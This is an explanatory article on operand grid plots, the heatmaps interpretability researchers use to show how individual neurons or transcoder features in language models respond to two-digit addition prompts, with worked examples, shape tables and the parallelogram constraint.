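# Operand grid plots: reading what arithmetic features in language models respond to

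## What is an operand grid plot, and how is one made?

An operand grid plot shows how one internal unit of a language model responds to every arithmetic problem in a fixed range. Each cell in the square grid stands for one pair of operands, the two numbers in a prompt such as "36+59=". The first operand, a, sets the cell's position along one side of the square, and the second, b, sets its position along the other. The cell's colour shows how strongly the unit responds to that prompt. For instance, a unit that responds only when b ends in 9 produces ten parallel stripes, and a reader can infer the rule from them.

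Operand grid plots are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe in human terms what the parts of a trained network compute. A language model learns to add from training on text, without being programmed to, and the ability is stored in a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. Addition of small numbers is a convenient first task to study because every prompt has one right answer and a researcher can run all the prompts in the range.

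Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, drew such pictures for individual neurons, mainly in the open model Llama3-8B. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic adopted the format in two companion papers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, credited the earlier work and applied the format to learned features, which are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the same pictures, calling them "operand plots", to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Others have since used similar displays, such as the interactive heatmaps of single neurons in Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, where the reader can hover over a cell to see the input behind it.

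### Neurons and features

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words, single characters or whole numbers. At each token position it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and its layers add to that list one after another. Attention moves information between positions. The feedforward block, or MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works within a single position: it computes a longer hidden list from the residual stream and then condenses that list into an output, which goes back into the stream. Each entry of the hidden list is a neuron, and the value of the entry at a given token is the neuron's activation. Nikankin and colleagues write the block's output as a sum over neurons:

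output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Here hₙ is the activation of neuron n at this token, and vₙ is the neuron's vector, which is the same for every input. The activation is the natural thing to plot because only it changes from prompt to prompt.

The entries of the block's output are not neurons in this sense, and confusing the two can greatly change a result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times fewer components when using entries of the hidden list than when using entries of the output.

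Even so, many neurons respond to several things that have no evident connection. Such a neuron is polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept ends up spread over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues try to undo the spreading with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a second network that they train to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLP blocks. The CLT has its own hidden entries, called features, and far more of them: up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature takes its input from the residual stream x at one layer and computes

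activation = JumpReLU(w · x)

where w is the feature's own list of encoder weights, and JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The feature can then contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at its own layer and at every later one. Training penalises reconstruction error and also penalises activity, so most features are silent most of the time. In the largest CLT for Haiku, an average of 235 features are active at any one token.

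The gain in clarity is only partial. The same CLT has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and some features are polysemantic. For example, one feature in Ameisen and colleagues' study of a question about Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player. Below, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature where the difference does not matter.

### From 10,000 prompts to one picture

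The Anthropic papers fix one form of words, "calc: a+b=", and let a and b each run from 0 to 99. That makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 prompts. For each prompt they take the feature's activation at the "=" token, the last token of the prompt and the one from which the model has to produce its answer. That single number sets the colour of a single cell. In pseudocode:

```
grid = empty 100 × 100 table
for a in 0..99:
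    for b in 0..99:
        tokens = tokenize("calc: {a}+{b}=")
        run the model on tokens and store its internal values
        p = position of the "=" token
        x = residual stream at position p, at the feature's layer
        grid[a, b] = JumpReLU(w · x)
draw grid, one coloured cell per pair (a, b)
```

For a neuron, the last line of the inner loop stores hₙ at position p. Each run of the model yields the values of all units, so 10,000 runs of a very short prompt are enough for any number of plots. The recipe doesn't use the weights through which a feature affects later layers, so two features with identical grids could push the answer in opposite directions.

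The tables below show an invented unit on a grid of operands from 0 to 4, which is small enough to fill in by hand. The unit's value before the nonlinearity is a + b − 5, and the nonlinearity keeps positive values and sets all others to zero. On "3+4=" the value is 2, so the activation is 2. On "1+2=" the value is −2, so the activation is 0. The left table shows the values before the nonlinearity, the middle table shows the activations, and the right table shows attributions, under an assumption explained later.

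```
       before nonlinearity        activation         attribution
b=4    -1   0   1   2   3       0  0  1  2  3      0  0 -1  4  6
b=3    -2  -1   0   1   2       0  0  0  1  2      0  0  0 -1  4
b=2    -3  -2  -1   0   1       0  0  0  0  1      0  0  0  0 -1
b=1    -4  -3  -2  -1   0       0  0  0  0  0      0  0  0  0  0
b=0    -5  -4  -3  -2  -1       0  0  0  0  0      0  0  0  0  0
  a=    0   1   2   3   4       0  1  2  3  4      0  1  2  3  4
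```

An ordinary operand grid plot is the middle table in colour. Six of the 25 cells are coloured, all in one corner, and the colour deepens towards "4+4=". The plot makes it easy to see that the unit responds when the sum is 6 or more, and more strongly to larger sums.

### What the colour stands for

The three tables describe one and the same unit, and a reader who mistook one for another would go wrong.

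Activation is the standard choice and the one in both Anthropic papers, but it discards everything below the threshold. In the middle table, "0+0=" and "1+4=" look the same, although the unit was far from responding to one and close to responding to the other. The value before the nonlinearity, which Ameisen and colleagues call the preactivation, keeps that information. In the simplified copy of the model that they build for a single prompt, a feature's preactivation is also exactly the sum of the contributions that reach it from earlier features, tokens and error terms. But a plot of preactivations has no blank areas, so the edge of the response is hard to find. The edge also depends on the threshold. If the invented unit's threshold were 1.5 instead of 0, it would have three active cells instead of six.

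Attribution is a different kind of quantity, because it brings in the model's output. Arora and colleagues compute it in three steps. They choose a number m that summarises the output, such as the total of the five highest logits (a logit is the score that the model gives to a possible next token). They then estimate how m would change with a small change in the neuron's activation, which is the gradient of m. For this they use a version of the model in which they hold attention patterns, normalisation and the nonlinear factors inside the MLP fixed at their values on that prompt. Finally they multiply:

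attribution = activation × gradient of m

Their operand grids show this score, summed over the tokens of the prompt. The right-hand table imitates such a grid. In it, m is the logit of the correct answer, and the invented unit raises m at a rate of 2 when the answer is 7 or 8 and lowers it at a rate of 1 when the answer is 6. Three cells with positive activation therefore have negative scores. A blank cell in this kind of grid means either that the neuron was inactive or that it was active but its estimated effect was zero. Because the score is summed over all tokens, a coloured cell doesn't show where in the prompt the neuron was active.

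Nikankin and colleagues use an intermediate measure. For each prompt, they multiply a neuron's activation by the correct answer's logit in the neuron's output vector vₙ, without using a gradient. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes directly to the correct answer, and they use it when sorting neurons into types.

### Other choices that change the picture

The position of the reading matters most. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so at the token for a it has no information about b. A grid read at that token can only show bands that run straight across the square, whatever the unit does at later tokens. At "=" both operands are available. Nikankin and colleagues tested where the answer first appears in Llama3-8B by training linear classifiers to extract it from each layer at each position. The classifiers were highly accurate only at the final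 position, from layer 16 onwards, after a few attention heads had copied the operands there. A reading at "=" is therefore well suited to finding units that combine the two numbers, though it misses units that act at the operand tokens.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens matters nearly as much. Llama 3 8B represents "347" as a single token, as Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic*, and many other models also keep short numbers whole. Nikankin and colleagues accordingly restricted their prompts to operands and results between 0 and 1,000. A model with whole-number tokens must have the entire answer ready at "=". A model that writes numbers digit by digit needs only the leading digit there and can leave the ones digit for a later position, so the grid might not show a unit for "the sum ends in 5" even if the model has one. Baeumel and colleagues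 also vary the axes, plotting a neuron's mean activation against individual digits of the operands instead of whole operands. Such a plot is easier to read if the neuron responds to individual digits, but averaging can hide a response that depends on the rest of the number.

Ameisen and colleagues added the prefix "calc:" because a small 18-layer research model, which they call 18L, adds much better with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not need the prefix, but they kept it so that both models would get identical prompts. This was the right choice because attention can carry information from any earlier token to the "=", so two grids made with different prefixes would differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

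The colour scale affects which differences between cells are visible. If the scale runs from zero to the unit's own maximum, the six active cells of the invented unit appear at a third, two thirds and full strength. If all units share one scale, a weak unit may look blank. If every active cell gets the same colour, the outline is clear but differences in strength are lost. Features never go below zero, so their scale can start there, but neurons in models like Llama can take negative values and need a scale that covers both signs. Exaggerating faint cells can also mislead readers, since Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations are often polysemantic, which makes the faintest cells the least reliable guide to what a feature is for.

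Finally, the axes need labels. Without them, a reader who mixes up the two axes will mistake stripes that depend on a for stripes that depend on b, and can't detect the mistake from the pattern alone.

### Which models and which units

A plot can help explain how a model adds only if the model adds correctly. Ameisen and colleagues report that Haiku's most likely next token was the correct sum on 100% of these prompts, compared with 98.6% for 18L. On a full grid of 10,000 cells, 18L would get about 140 wrong, which is too few to disturb a pattern that covers hundreds of cells but enough to matter for a unit that responds to only a handful. Nikankin and colleagues were stricter and searched for the neurons involved in arithmetic using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

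The two Anthropic models have similar families of addition features, but those of 18L are less precise. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this may be reflected in 18L's slightly lower accuracy, and they chose Haiku for their main figures because its patterns are clearer. But each model also has its own transcoder, with at most 10 million features for 18L compared with 30 million for Haiku, so a blurred grid could come from the model or from the transcoder features that stand in for its neurons. Reconstruction error is lower for 18L, at about 11.5%, than for Haiku, but this does not establish which is the cause.

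Most of a transcoder's features have nothing to do with arithmetic, so researchers have to choose which ones to plot. When Ameisen and colleagues map the connections among Haiku's addition features, they keep those that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. For 18L, they publish an interactive display of the 2,931 features prominent on two-digit addition. The threshold of 10 is only 0.1% of the grid, but it excludes features that respond to very few pairs of operands. Exactly s + 1 pairs add up to s when s is at most 99, so a feature that responded only to the exact sum 5 would be active on six prompts and would be excluded. So would a feature for any single sum below 9 or above 189, or one that responded only to "36+59". There is no upper limit, so a feature that is active on nearly every addition prompt is kept, although its plot is an almost solid block of colour that shows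 little about which operands matter.

Choosing units by activity doesn't show that they affect the answer. Nikankin and colleagues instead chose neurons by their effect on it. They ran the model on one prompt, say "226−68=", replaced a single neuron's activation with its value from an unrelated prompt such as "21+17=", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted. After averaging over prompts, they found that 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. They drew separate grids of these neurons for each of the four operations, because about 45% of the important neurons for any one operation were important only for that operation. Plots chosen this way will look tidier than plots chosen by activity, so judging how common clean patterns are requires knowing how the plots were chosen.

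### The two companion plots

Ameisen and colleagues show the grid beside two plots of weights, each covering the number tokens from 0 to 99.

The output weight plot shows how much the feature's activity directly raises or lowers the score of each number as the next token. The researchers looked at numbers up to 999 but printed only the first hundred for simplicity. The longer range helps identify a feature that promotes 95, 195, 295 and so on, which looks like a feature for 95 alone in the shorter plot.

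The embedding weight plot shows how strongly each number token's initial vector, before any layer has altered it, pushes the feature towards being active. It is most useful for features that respond at the operand tokens, because a grid read at "=" shows nothing for them.

Both plots show connections that are the same for every prompt, whether or not the model ever uses them, whereas the grid records what happened on 10,000 runs.

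### Why the grid counts as a complete description

Ameisen and colleagues call these plots "complete descriptions of the CLT features as functions" on this restricted domain. A feature's activation at the "=" token depends only on the prompt. If the only allowed prompts are "calc: a+b=" with both operands below 100, the feature is a function with 10,000 possible inputs, and a table of its value on every input defines it completely. Strictly, this is true of the stored numbers, since a printed plot loses any differences its colour scale cannot show.

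A feature's grid is a complete description only for one prompt wording, one token and one range of numbers. The feature belongs to the transcoder, which approximates the model and is not part of it. A neuron's grid is complete only within the same limits, but the neuron is part of the model.

The usual way to find out what a feature means offers no such guarantee. Researchers search a large body of text for the passages on which the feature is most active, add some with weaker activity, and look for what they have in common. Ameisen and colleagues use this method throughout their work and call it standard though incomplete. The passages are only a sample, and they cover arithmetic unevenly because ordinary text contains some sums often and others hardly at all.

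The rule may also be hard to see in the passages that do turn up. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Its examples in ordinary text include academic citations, one of them to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The reader has to reconstruct the addition, which starts from 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. Someone who saw only a page of such citations could reasonably label the feature "references to scientific journals". On the grid, a feature that followed the rule exactly would colour 200 cells, 100 for each order of the two endings, and leave the other 9,800 blank. Those blank cells rule out wider guesses, such as "any number ending in 6" or "any sum ending in 5", and a list of top-activating passages has no counterpart to them.

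## Which shape on the grid stands for which rule?

A rule such as "the sum ends in 5" holds for some pairs of operands. If a unit follows the rule exactly, its coloured cells are those pairs. Reading a plot means working backwards from the coloured cells to the shortest rule that fits them.

In the descriptions below, a runs from left to right and b from bottom to top, as in the tables for the invented unit. Some published plots swap the axes. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, associate horizontal lines with the first operand, which is correct only when a is on the vertical axis.

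The table lists the basic shapes for operands from 0 to 99. "Near" has no fixed meaning, so the limits in the rows that use it are only examples. "x mod 10" is the remainder from dividing x by 10, which is the last digit of x.

| Rule | Set of pairs (a, b) | Picture | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is 36 | a = 36 | one vertical stripe | 100 |
| a ends in 6 | a mod 10 = 6 | ten vertical stripes | 1,000 |
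| a is near 30 | 25 ≤ a ≤ 35 | one wide vertical stripe | 1,100 |
| the sum is 95 | a + b = 95 | one diagonal | 96 |
| the sum ends in 5 | (a + b) mod 10 = 5 | parallel diagonals, ten apart | 1,000 |
| the sum is near 92 | 88 ≤ a + b ≤ 96 | one wide diagonal band | 837 |
| the tens digit of the sum is 9 | (a + b) mod 100 ≥ 90 | two bands, a hundred apart | 1,000 |
| a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | a mod 10 = 6 and b mod 10 = 9 | lattice of isolated cells | 100 |
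| one operand ends in 6, the other in 9 | the same, in either order | two interleaved lattices | 200 |
| a is near 36 and b is near 60 | 31 ≤ a ≤ 41 and 55 ≤ b ≤ 65 | one patch | 121 |
| the operands are equal | a = b | one line, across the sum diagonals | 100 |

The number of cells is a useful check but doesn't identify the rule. Four of these shapes look nothing alike, yet each has exactly 1,000 cells or would with slightly different limits.

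### Stripes

Every cell in a column has the same a, so a rule about a alone holds or fails for the whole column. The rule "a is 36" therefore colours one column, and "a ends in 6" colours the columns for 6, 16, 26 and so on up to 96. Rules about b colour rows in the same way. A unit that responds to a property of one operand is an add feature, which Ameisen and colleagues call an "add function feature".

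They put units that respond when either operand has the property in the same family. If the rule is "at least one operand ends in 6", ten coloured columns cross ten coloured rows. The total is 1,900 coloured cells rather than 2,000, because the 100 cells at the crossings belong to both a column and a row.

A wide stripe stands for either a range or an approximate size, and only the depth of colour distinguishes the two. The rule "a is in the 50s" produces a solid stripe ten columns wide with sharp edges, whereas the stripe for "a is near 55" might be strongest in the middle and fade on both sides.

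Some rules produce the same shape on this grid. For example, "a is 36" and "a ends in 36" colour the same column because no other number below 100 ends in 36. Telling them apart requires prompts with larger operands, such as 136.

### Diagonals

A sum feature is a unit that responds to a property of the sum, whichever operands produce it. Moving one cell right and one cell down raises a by 1 and lowers b by 1, so all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal that slopes from upper left to lower right. The diagonal for sum s has s + 1 cells if s is at most 99, and 199 − s cells if s is larger. The longest diagonal, for 99, runs from corner to corner, and the one for 198 is the single cell "99+99".

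The rule "the sum ends in 5" picks out twenty diagonals, for the sums 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195. The ten below 100 have 510 cells and the ten above have 490, which makes 1,000 in total. Counting by column is quicker. For any value of a, exactly ten values of b give a sum that ends in 5, so each of the 100 columns has ten coloured cells.

The same argument works for other remainders. If n divides 100, a rule that fixes the remainder of a, b or a + b when divided by n colours 10,000/n cells. Ameisen and colleagues found many features that depend on the remainder after dividing by 10 or 100, and fewer for 2, 5, 25 or 50, all of which divide 100. A unit that responds when a + b is even would colour 5,000 cells in a checkerboard. This pattern has diagonals in both directions because a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd.

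For sums, unlike single operands, the grid can distinguish an exact number from its last two digits. The rule "the sum is 95" gives a single diagonal. The rule "the sum ends in 95" gives the same diagonal plus the four cells near the upper right corner where the sum is 195: "96+99", "97+98", "98+97" and "99+96". A reader could easily miss those four cells in a small picture.

Identifying the rule "the tens digit of the sum is 9" also depends on this corner. The rule's main band has 955 cells, for sums from 90 to 99, and the other 45 cells form a triangle in the corner, for sums from 190 to 198. If the triangle is empty, the unit may be responding to the range 90 to 99, or to sums that start with 9. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that start with particular digits. A feature for sums that start with 9 would also have a short diagonal of ten cells near the lower left corner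 if it counted the one-digit number 9.

### Isolated cells and patches

Dots indicate a rule that requires both a condition on a and a condition on b, because only the cells where the matching columns and rows cross are coloured. For example, the ten columns for "a ends in 6" and the ten rows for "b ends in 9" cross at 100 cells, each ten cells from its nearest neighbours. Crossing lines indicate a rule that either condition can satisfy, because the matching columns and rows are then coloured along their whole length, which makes 1,900 cells in this example.

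A lookup-table feature is a unit that responds to a combination of operand properties. It is named after the table of one-digit sums that schoolchildren memorise. For example, a unit for _6 + _9, where the underscore stands for any digits, responds when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, which forms a lattice on the grid. Such a unit may respond to one order of the endings or to both. These lattices come before the sum diagonals in the model's computation.

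Every cell of the _6 + _9 lattice lies on a diagonal for sums that end in 5. The same is true of _0 + _5, _1 + _4, _2 + _3 and _7 + _8. Each of the five combinations colours 200 cells if it accepts both orders, and together they cover all 1,000 cells where the sum ends in 5, without overlapping. A lattice with only some of these combinations could be mistaken for broken diagonals, so the gaps between the dots matter as much as the direction in which they line up.

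If the two conditions concern approximate size, the result is a patch. In the table's example, a and b can each take 11 values, which gives 121 cells. The patch narrows down the sum much less than it narrows down either operand, since the sum can take 21 values, from 86 in the lower left corner to 106 in the upper right. In general, a patch m columns wide and n rows high covers m + n − 1 different sums. A patch can be hard to tell from a band if only a small part of the grid is visible, but on the whole grid only the band continues to the edges.

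### The line where the operands are equal

The line a = b runs from lower left to upper right and crosses the diagonal for each even sum once. A unit that is active only on this line responds to the operands being equal, and its activity doesn't indicate how large the sum is. Lines parallel to it connect cells with the same difference, a − b, so on a grid for subtraction prompts, units that respond to the result would show lines in this direction.

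The line a = b is also useful for checking other shapes. Since a + b equals b + a, any rule about the sum must give a picture that stays the same when reflected across this line. If the picture changes, the unit's response depends on which operand comes first. The lattice for "a ends in 6 and b ends in 9" changes when reflected, but it would stay the same if the rule also accepted the reverse order. Symmetry doesn't establish that a unit responds to the sum, because the picture for "both operands end in 9" is symmetric too.

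### What an empty region can mean

Several causes can produce the same blank region, and only some of them justify adding a condition to the rule.

The simplest cause of an empty region is a condition that fails there. Suppose a unit follows the rule "the sum ends in 5 and is below 100". It colours ten diagonals, with 510 cells, and leaves the upper right half of the grid empty. A unit for "the sum ends in 5" would colour another ten diagonals in that half, so the empty half is the only evidence on the grid for the extra condition. If the operands went no higher than 49, the largest sum would be 98 and both units would colour the same cells.

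The edge of the empty region shows which quantity the extra condition depends on. An edge along the diagonal a + b = 100 suggests that it depends on the size of the sum. If the rule were "the sum ends in 5 and a is below 50", the edge would be vertical and the unit would have 500 active cells.

A threshold can produce the same edge without any test for 100. Consider an invented unit with the following value before its threshold:

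- 3 − (a + b)/50 if the sum ends in 5
- −(a + b)/50 otherwise

With a threshold of 1, the unit is active at a sum of 95, where the value is 1.1, and inactive at 105, where it is 0.9. It colours the same 510 cells as before, although nothing in its formula treats 100 specially. With a threshold of 0, it would be active for sums up to 145. The response falls steadily from 2.9 at a sum of 5 to 1.1 at a sum of 95, which suggests that the threshold creates the edge. A sharp edge doesn't rule this out, because JumpReLU makes the activation drop from 1.1 straight to 0. Plotting the preactivations would show that the value on the diagonal for 105 is just below the threshold.

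Another possibility is that an earlier feature for "the sum is at least 100" pushes the unit's value down by as much as the ones-digit features push it up. The active cells would still fit the rule "the sum ends in 5 and is below 100", but half the grid would be blank because of a negative connection, which the grid doesn't show.

Finding such a connection is harder than it sounds. Ameisen and colleagues define a virtual weight V between two features, which measures how strongly the output of the earlier one pushes the later one up or down. Because millions of features share the residual stream, many large virtual weights link features that are never active together and so never affect anything. To remove these, they multiply V by a factor that depends on joint activity:

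weighted connection = V × mean(earlier activation × later activation) / mean(later activation)

They acknowledge that this measure handles inhibition poorly, and this example shows why. The suppressing feature is active only on sums of 100 or more and the suppressed unit only on sums below 100, so the product of their activations is always zero on these prompts, and so is the weighted connection. In general, the measure detects less of the suppression when the suppression works better. The unweighted V would still be negative.

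Finally, another transcoder feature may cover some of the cases. If a separate feature responds to the exact sum 95, a feature for "the sum ends in 5" might be inactive on that diagonal and colour only 904 cells. This gap would reflect how the transcoder split the cases among its features, and would not show that the model treats 95 as an exception.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a neuron's activity can go missing in this way, or through a threshold. The paper matches a feature to a neuron if their weights show that both read from and write to nearly the same directions. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the median matched feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. If that ratio held for addition prompts, about two thirds of the cells that a neuron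 colours would be blank on the matching feature's grid. But the ratio compares overall firing rates, not counts over arithmetic prompts, and the transcoder covers a single layer, unlike Anthropic's.

The ratio also doesn't identify the cause. A threshold would remove the neuron's weakest responses, while another feature could take over strong ones too. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the neuron's activation predicts very well whether the feature is active, but this doesn't settle the question. Most tokens activate neither, so even a feature that picked a random third of the neuron's cases would be easy to predict. Plotting the neuron's grid next to the feature's would show whether the neuron responds in the region the feature leaves blank.

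### What a unit computes, and how precisely

Ameisen and colleagues classify addition features by their computational role and by properties of the condition they respond to, such as its precision and whether it repeats. The role is whether a feature responds to an operand, a combination of operands or the sum, and it determines the direction of the shape on the grid. Precision determines the shape's thickness, and repetition determines whether there are several copies. Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe repeating patterns as information about remainders and smeared patterns as less precise versions of the other shapes.

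The features found for "36+59=" include examples of every role, both for the ones digit and for approximate size. Features for approximate size are called magnitude features, and a tilde means "approximately".

| Role | Ones digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Add feature | add _9: ten stripes | add ~57: one wide stripe |
| Lookup-table feature | _6 + _9: a lattice | ~36 + ~60: a patch |
| Sum feature | sum = _5: parallel diagonals | sum ~92: one wide band |

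Some conditions also have exact limits, with widths such as 2 or 10, while fuzzy ones have widths from 2 to 50. Some features respond to numbers that start with certain digits, but they have little influence on the answers to these prompts.

The table leaves out features with nearly solid grids and those labelled miscellaneous. The miscellaneous features often look like hybrids of the standard shapes, and Ameisen and colleagues report that they have less influence on the output. Since the researchers assigned all the labels by hand, the boundary between a standard shape and a hybrid is partly a matter of judgement.

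The classification broadly agrees with the earlier one for neurons. Nikankin and colleagues' operand heuristics correspond to add features, and their result heuristics to sum features. However, they can give a neuron more than one label. Neuron 3168 in layer 30, for instance, has one label for results that match the digit pattern "005" and another for results between 4 and 6. The three number tokens that this neuron promotes most are "5", "005" and "05", so the two labels could be narrow and broad descriptions of the same behavior. On an addition grid, the narrow rule would cover the six cells with a sum of 5, and the broad rule would also cover the twelve cells with sums of 4 or 6.

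### Reading 36 + 59 = 95 from the plots

The cell (36, 59) lies in all six shapes in the table above. It also lies on the line for "the sum ends in 95", which has its own feature in the model. Each of these shapes contains many other operand pairs, so the answer is determined only where shapes overlap.

Lindsey and colleagues trace two paths through these features. On one path, "add ~57" leads to "~36 + ~60" and then to "sum ~92". On the other, "add _9" leads to "_6 + _9" and then to "sum = _5". The researchers also suppressed parts of either path, and the results largely support this division.

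The rough path only narrows the answer to a range around 95. The patch for ~36 + ~60 is centred on a sum of 96. In the same graph, the patch for ~40 + ~50 is centred on 90, and the band is centred on 92. The ones digit is needed to determine which number in that range is the answer.

The sketch below enlarges the 121 cells of the example patch for ~36 + ~60. The sign # marks the cells that also belong to _6 + _9 in either order, o marks the other cells with a sum of 95, and x marks the cells with a sum of 105.

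```
 b=65   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  x  .
 b=64   o  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  x
 b=63   .  o  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 b=62   .  .  o  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 b=61   .  .  .  o  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 b=60   .  .  .  .  o  .  .  .  .  .  .
 b=59   .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  .  .
 b=58   .  .  .  .  .  .  o  .  .  .  .
 b=57   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  o  .  .  .
 b=56   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  #  .  .
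 b=55   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  o  .
   a=  31 32 33 34 35 36 37 38 39 40 41
```

The patch and the lattice share only two cells, "36+59" and "39+56", both with the answer 95. If the ones-digit information were only that the sum ends in 5, twelve cells of the patch would remain, ten with the answer 95 and two with the answer 105. The patch covers 21 different sums, and some of them share a last digit, so the last digit isn't always enough to identify the sum.

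A narrow enough band, combined with the diagonals for "the sum ends in 5", leaves only one possible answer. The diagonals allow twenty answers, from 5 to 195, and a band from 88 to 96 allows nine, but only 95 is in both sets. On the grid, the overlap is the whole diagonal a + b = 95, which has 96 cells. Every pair of operands on that diagonal has the same sum, so the model doesn't need to identify the pair to get the answer.

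Any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit exactly once, so a band with sharp edges can work for every last digit only if it includes the correct sum and covers at most ten consecutive sums. In a band of eleven, the first and last sums end in the same digit, so the ones digit can't separate them.

A wider band may still work for a particular prompt. For "36+59", a band centred on 92 has to extend at least 3 in each direction to include the answer, 95, and it can extend up to 6 without including 85. A band from 86 to 98, which covers thirteen sums, therefore still leaves 95 as the only answer. For "36+60", whose answer is 96, the same band would leave both 86 and 96.

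Many of the model's bands are fuzzy, and some of the fuzzy ranges that Ameisen and colleagues report are much wider than ten. Such a band can still be useful if its effect weakens with distance from the centre, because the contributions of different features to the score of each possible answer add up. To see how, suppose that a ones-digit feature adds 5 points to every number ending in 5. Suppose also that a band adds 6 points to 92, one point less for each step away from it, and nothing from six steps onwards. The leading candidates then score as follows:

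| Candidate | From the ones digit | From the band | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 92 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 95 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 105 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The correct answer, 95, still scores highest, though the band alone gives 92 the highest score. Two requirements replace the limit of ten. First, the centre of the band must be less than 5 away from the true sum, or another number with the same last digit will be at least as close to the centre. Second, the ones digit must add more points than the band loses between its centre and the true sum, a loss of 3 points here. If the ones digit added only 2 points, 95 would score 5 and the model would answer 92.

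In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two paths contribute directly to the output and also to the feature for "the sum ends in 95". That feature colours 100 cells, 96 on the diagonal where the sum is 95 and four near the corner where it is 195. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost no addition features represent the complete answer until the very last layers, so a plot with one long thin diagonal most likely belongs to a unit near the end of the model.

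## Why do isolated cells and patches come before diagonals?

Simple algebra largely explains the order in which the shapes appear inside the model. A unit that only adds separate contributions from a and b can produce a stripe, a one-way lattice or a patch, but not a sum diagonal. Ameisen and colleagues call the reason a "parallelogram constraint".

### The constraint and its proof

Take a unit at the "=" token, just after attention has copied information about both operands there. If nothing has yet combined the two, the unit's value before its threshold is

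P(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c

where u(a) is whatever a contributes, v(b) is whatever b contributes, and c is the same for every prompt. The functions u and v can take any form. For example, u could be 1 for every number that ends in 6 and 0 for all others.

The constraint concerns two active cells, (x, y) and (z, w). If the unit is active on both, it must also be active on (x, w) or (z, y). To prove this, add up the values:

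P(x, y) + P(z, w) = u(x) + v(y) + u(z) + v(w) + 2c = P(x, w) + P(z, y)

Call the threshold θ. Both values on the left exceed θ, so their total exceeds 2θ, and the total on the right does too. Two numbers that are both at most θ cannot add up to more than 2θ, so at least one value on the right exceeds θ.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit for "the sum is 5". The table shows the sums for four prompts.

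```
        a=1   a=2
b=4      5     6
b=3      4     5
```

The unit should be active on "1+4" and "2+3" and inactive on "1+3" and "2+4". Suppose its threshold is 0 and its value is 2 on "1+4" and 1 on "2+3". The values on "1+3" and "2+4" must then add up to 3, so they can't both be zero or less, and lowering one raises the other by the same amount. If the value on "1+3" is −4, the value on "2+4" is 7, and the unit responds more strongly to a sum of 6 than to either sum of 5.

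### Using the constraint to test a plot

In this test, the four cells are the corners of a rectangle on the grid. Two active cells in different rows and columns form opposite corners. If the other two corners are both blank, the unit did not get its response by adding separate contributions from a and b.

| Shape | Two active cells | Other two corners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ends in 6 (stripes) | (36, 10), (46, 70) | both active | passes |
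| a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 (one-way lattice) | (36, 59), (46, 19) | both active | passes |
| a from 31 to 41, b from 55 to 65 (patch) | (31, 65), (41, 55) | both active | passes |
| sum of 100 or more (half the grid) | (20, 90), (90, 20) | (90, 90) active | passes |
| sum is 95 (one diagonal) | (36, 59), (37, 58) | sums 94 and 96, both blank | fails |
| sum ends in 5 (repeated diagonals) | (36, 59), (37, 58) | sums 94 and 96, both blank | fails |
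| sum from 88 to 96 (long narrow band) | (20, 72), (30, 62) | sums 82 and 102, both blank | fails |
| a = b (line) | (10, 10), (20, 20) | both blank | fails |

A shape fails if even one rectangle has two blank corners, so finding one rectangle with all four corners active proves little. On the plot for "the sum ends in 5", for example, the cells (36, 59) and (46, 49) form a rectangle whose other corners have sums of 85 and 105, so both are active. This plot fails only on rectangles whose sides are not multiples of ten. On the narrow band, two cells with a sum of 92 must be at least five columns apart for both other corners to fall outside the band.

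The grid contains about 24.5 million rectangles, but a program doesn't have to try them all. For each value of a, it can list the values of b for which the unit is active. The grid passes if, for any two columns, one list contains the other. If neither does, each column has an active row that the other lacks, and those two cells form a failing rectangle. Sorting the columns by their number of active cells reduces the work to 99 comparisons:

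```
columns = for each a, the set of b where the unit is active
sort columns by size, smallest first
for each column C and the next column D:
    if C is not contained in D: the grid fails
otherwise the grid passes
```

Conversely, for any grid that passes, some choice of u and v produces exactly that outline. One choice sets u(a) to the number of active cells in column a. It sets v(b) to ½ minus the size of the smallest column that is active in row b, or to a large negative number if the row has no active cells. With c = 0 and a threshold of 0, the unit is active on exactly the grid's active cells.

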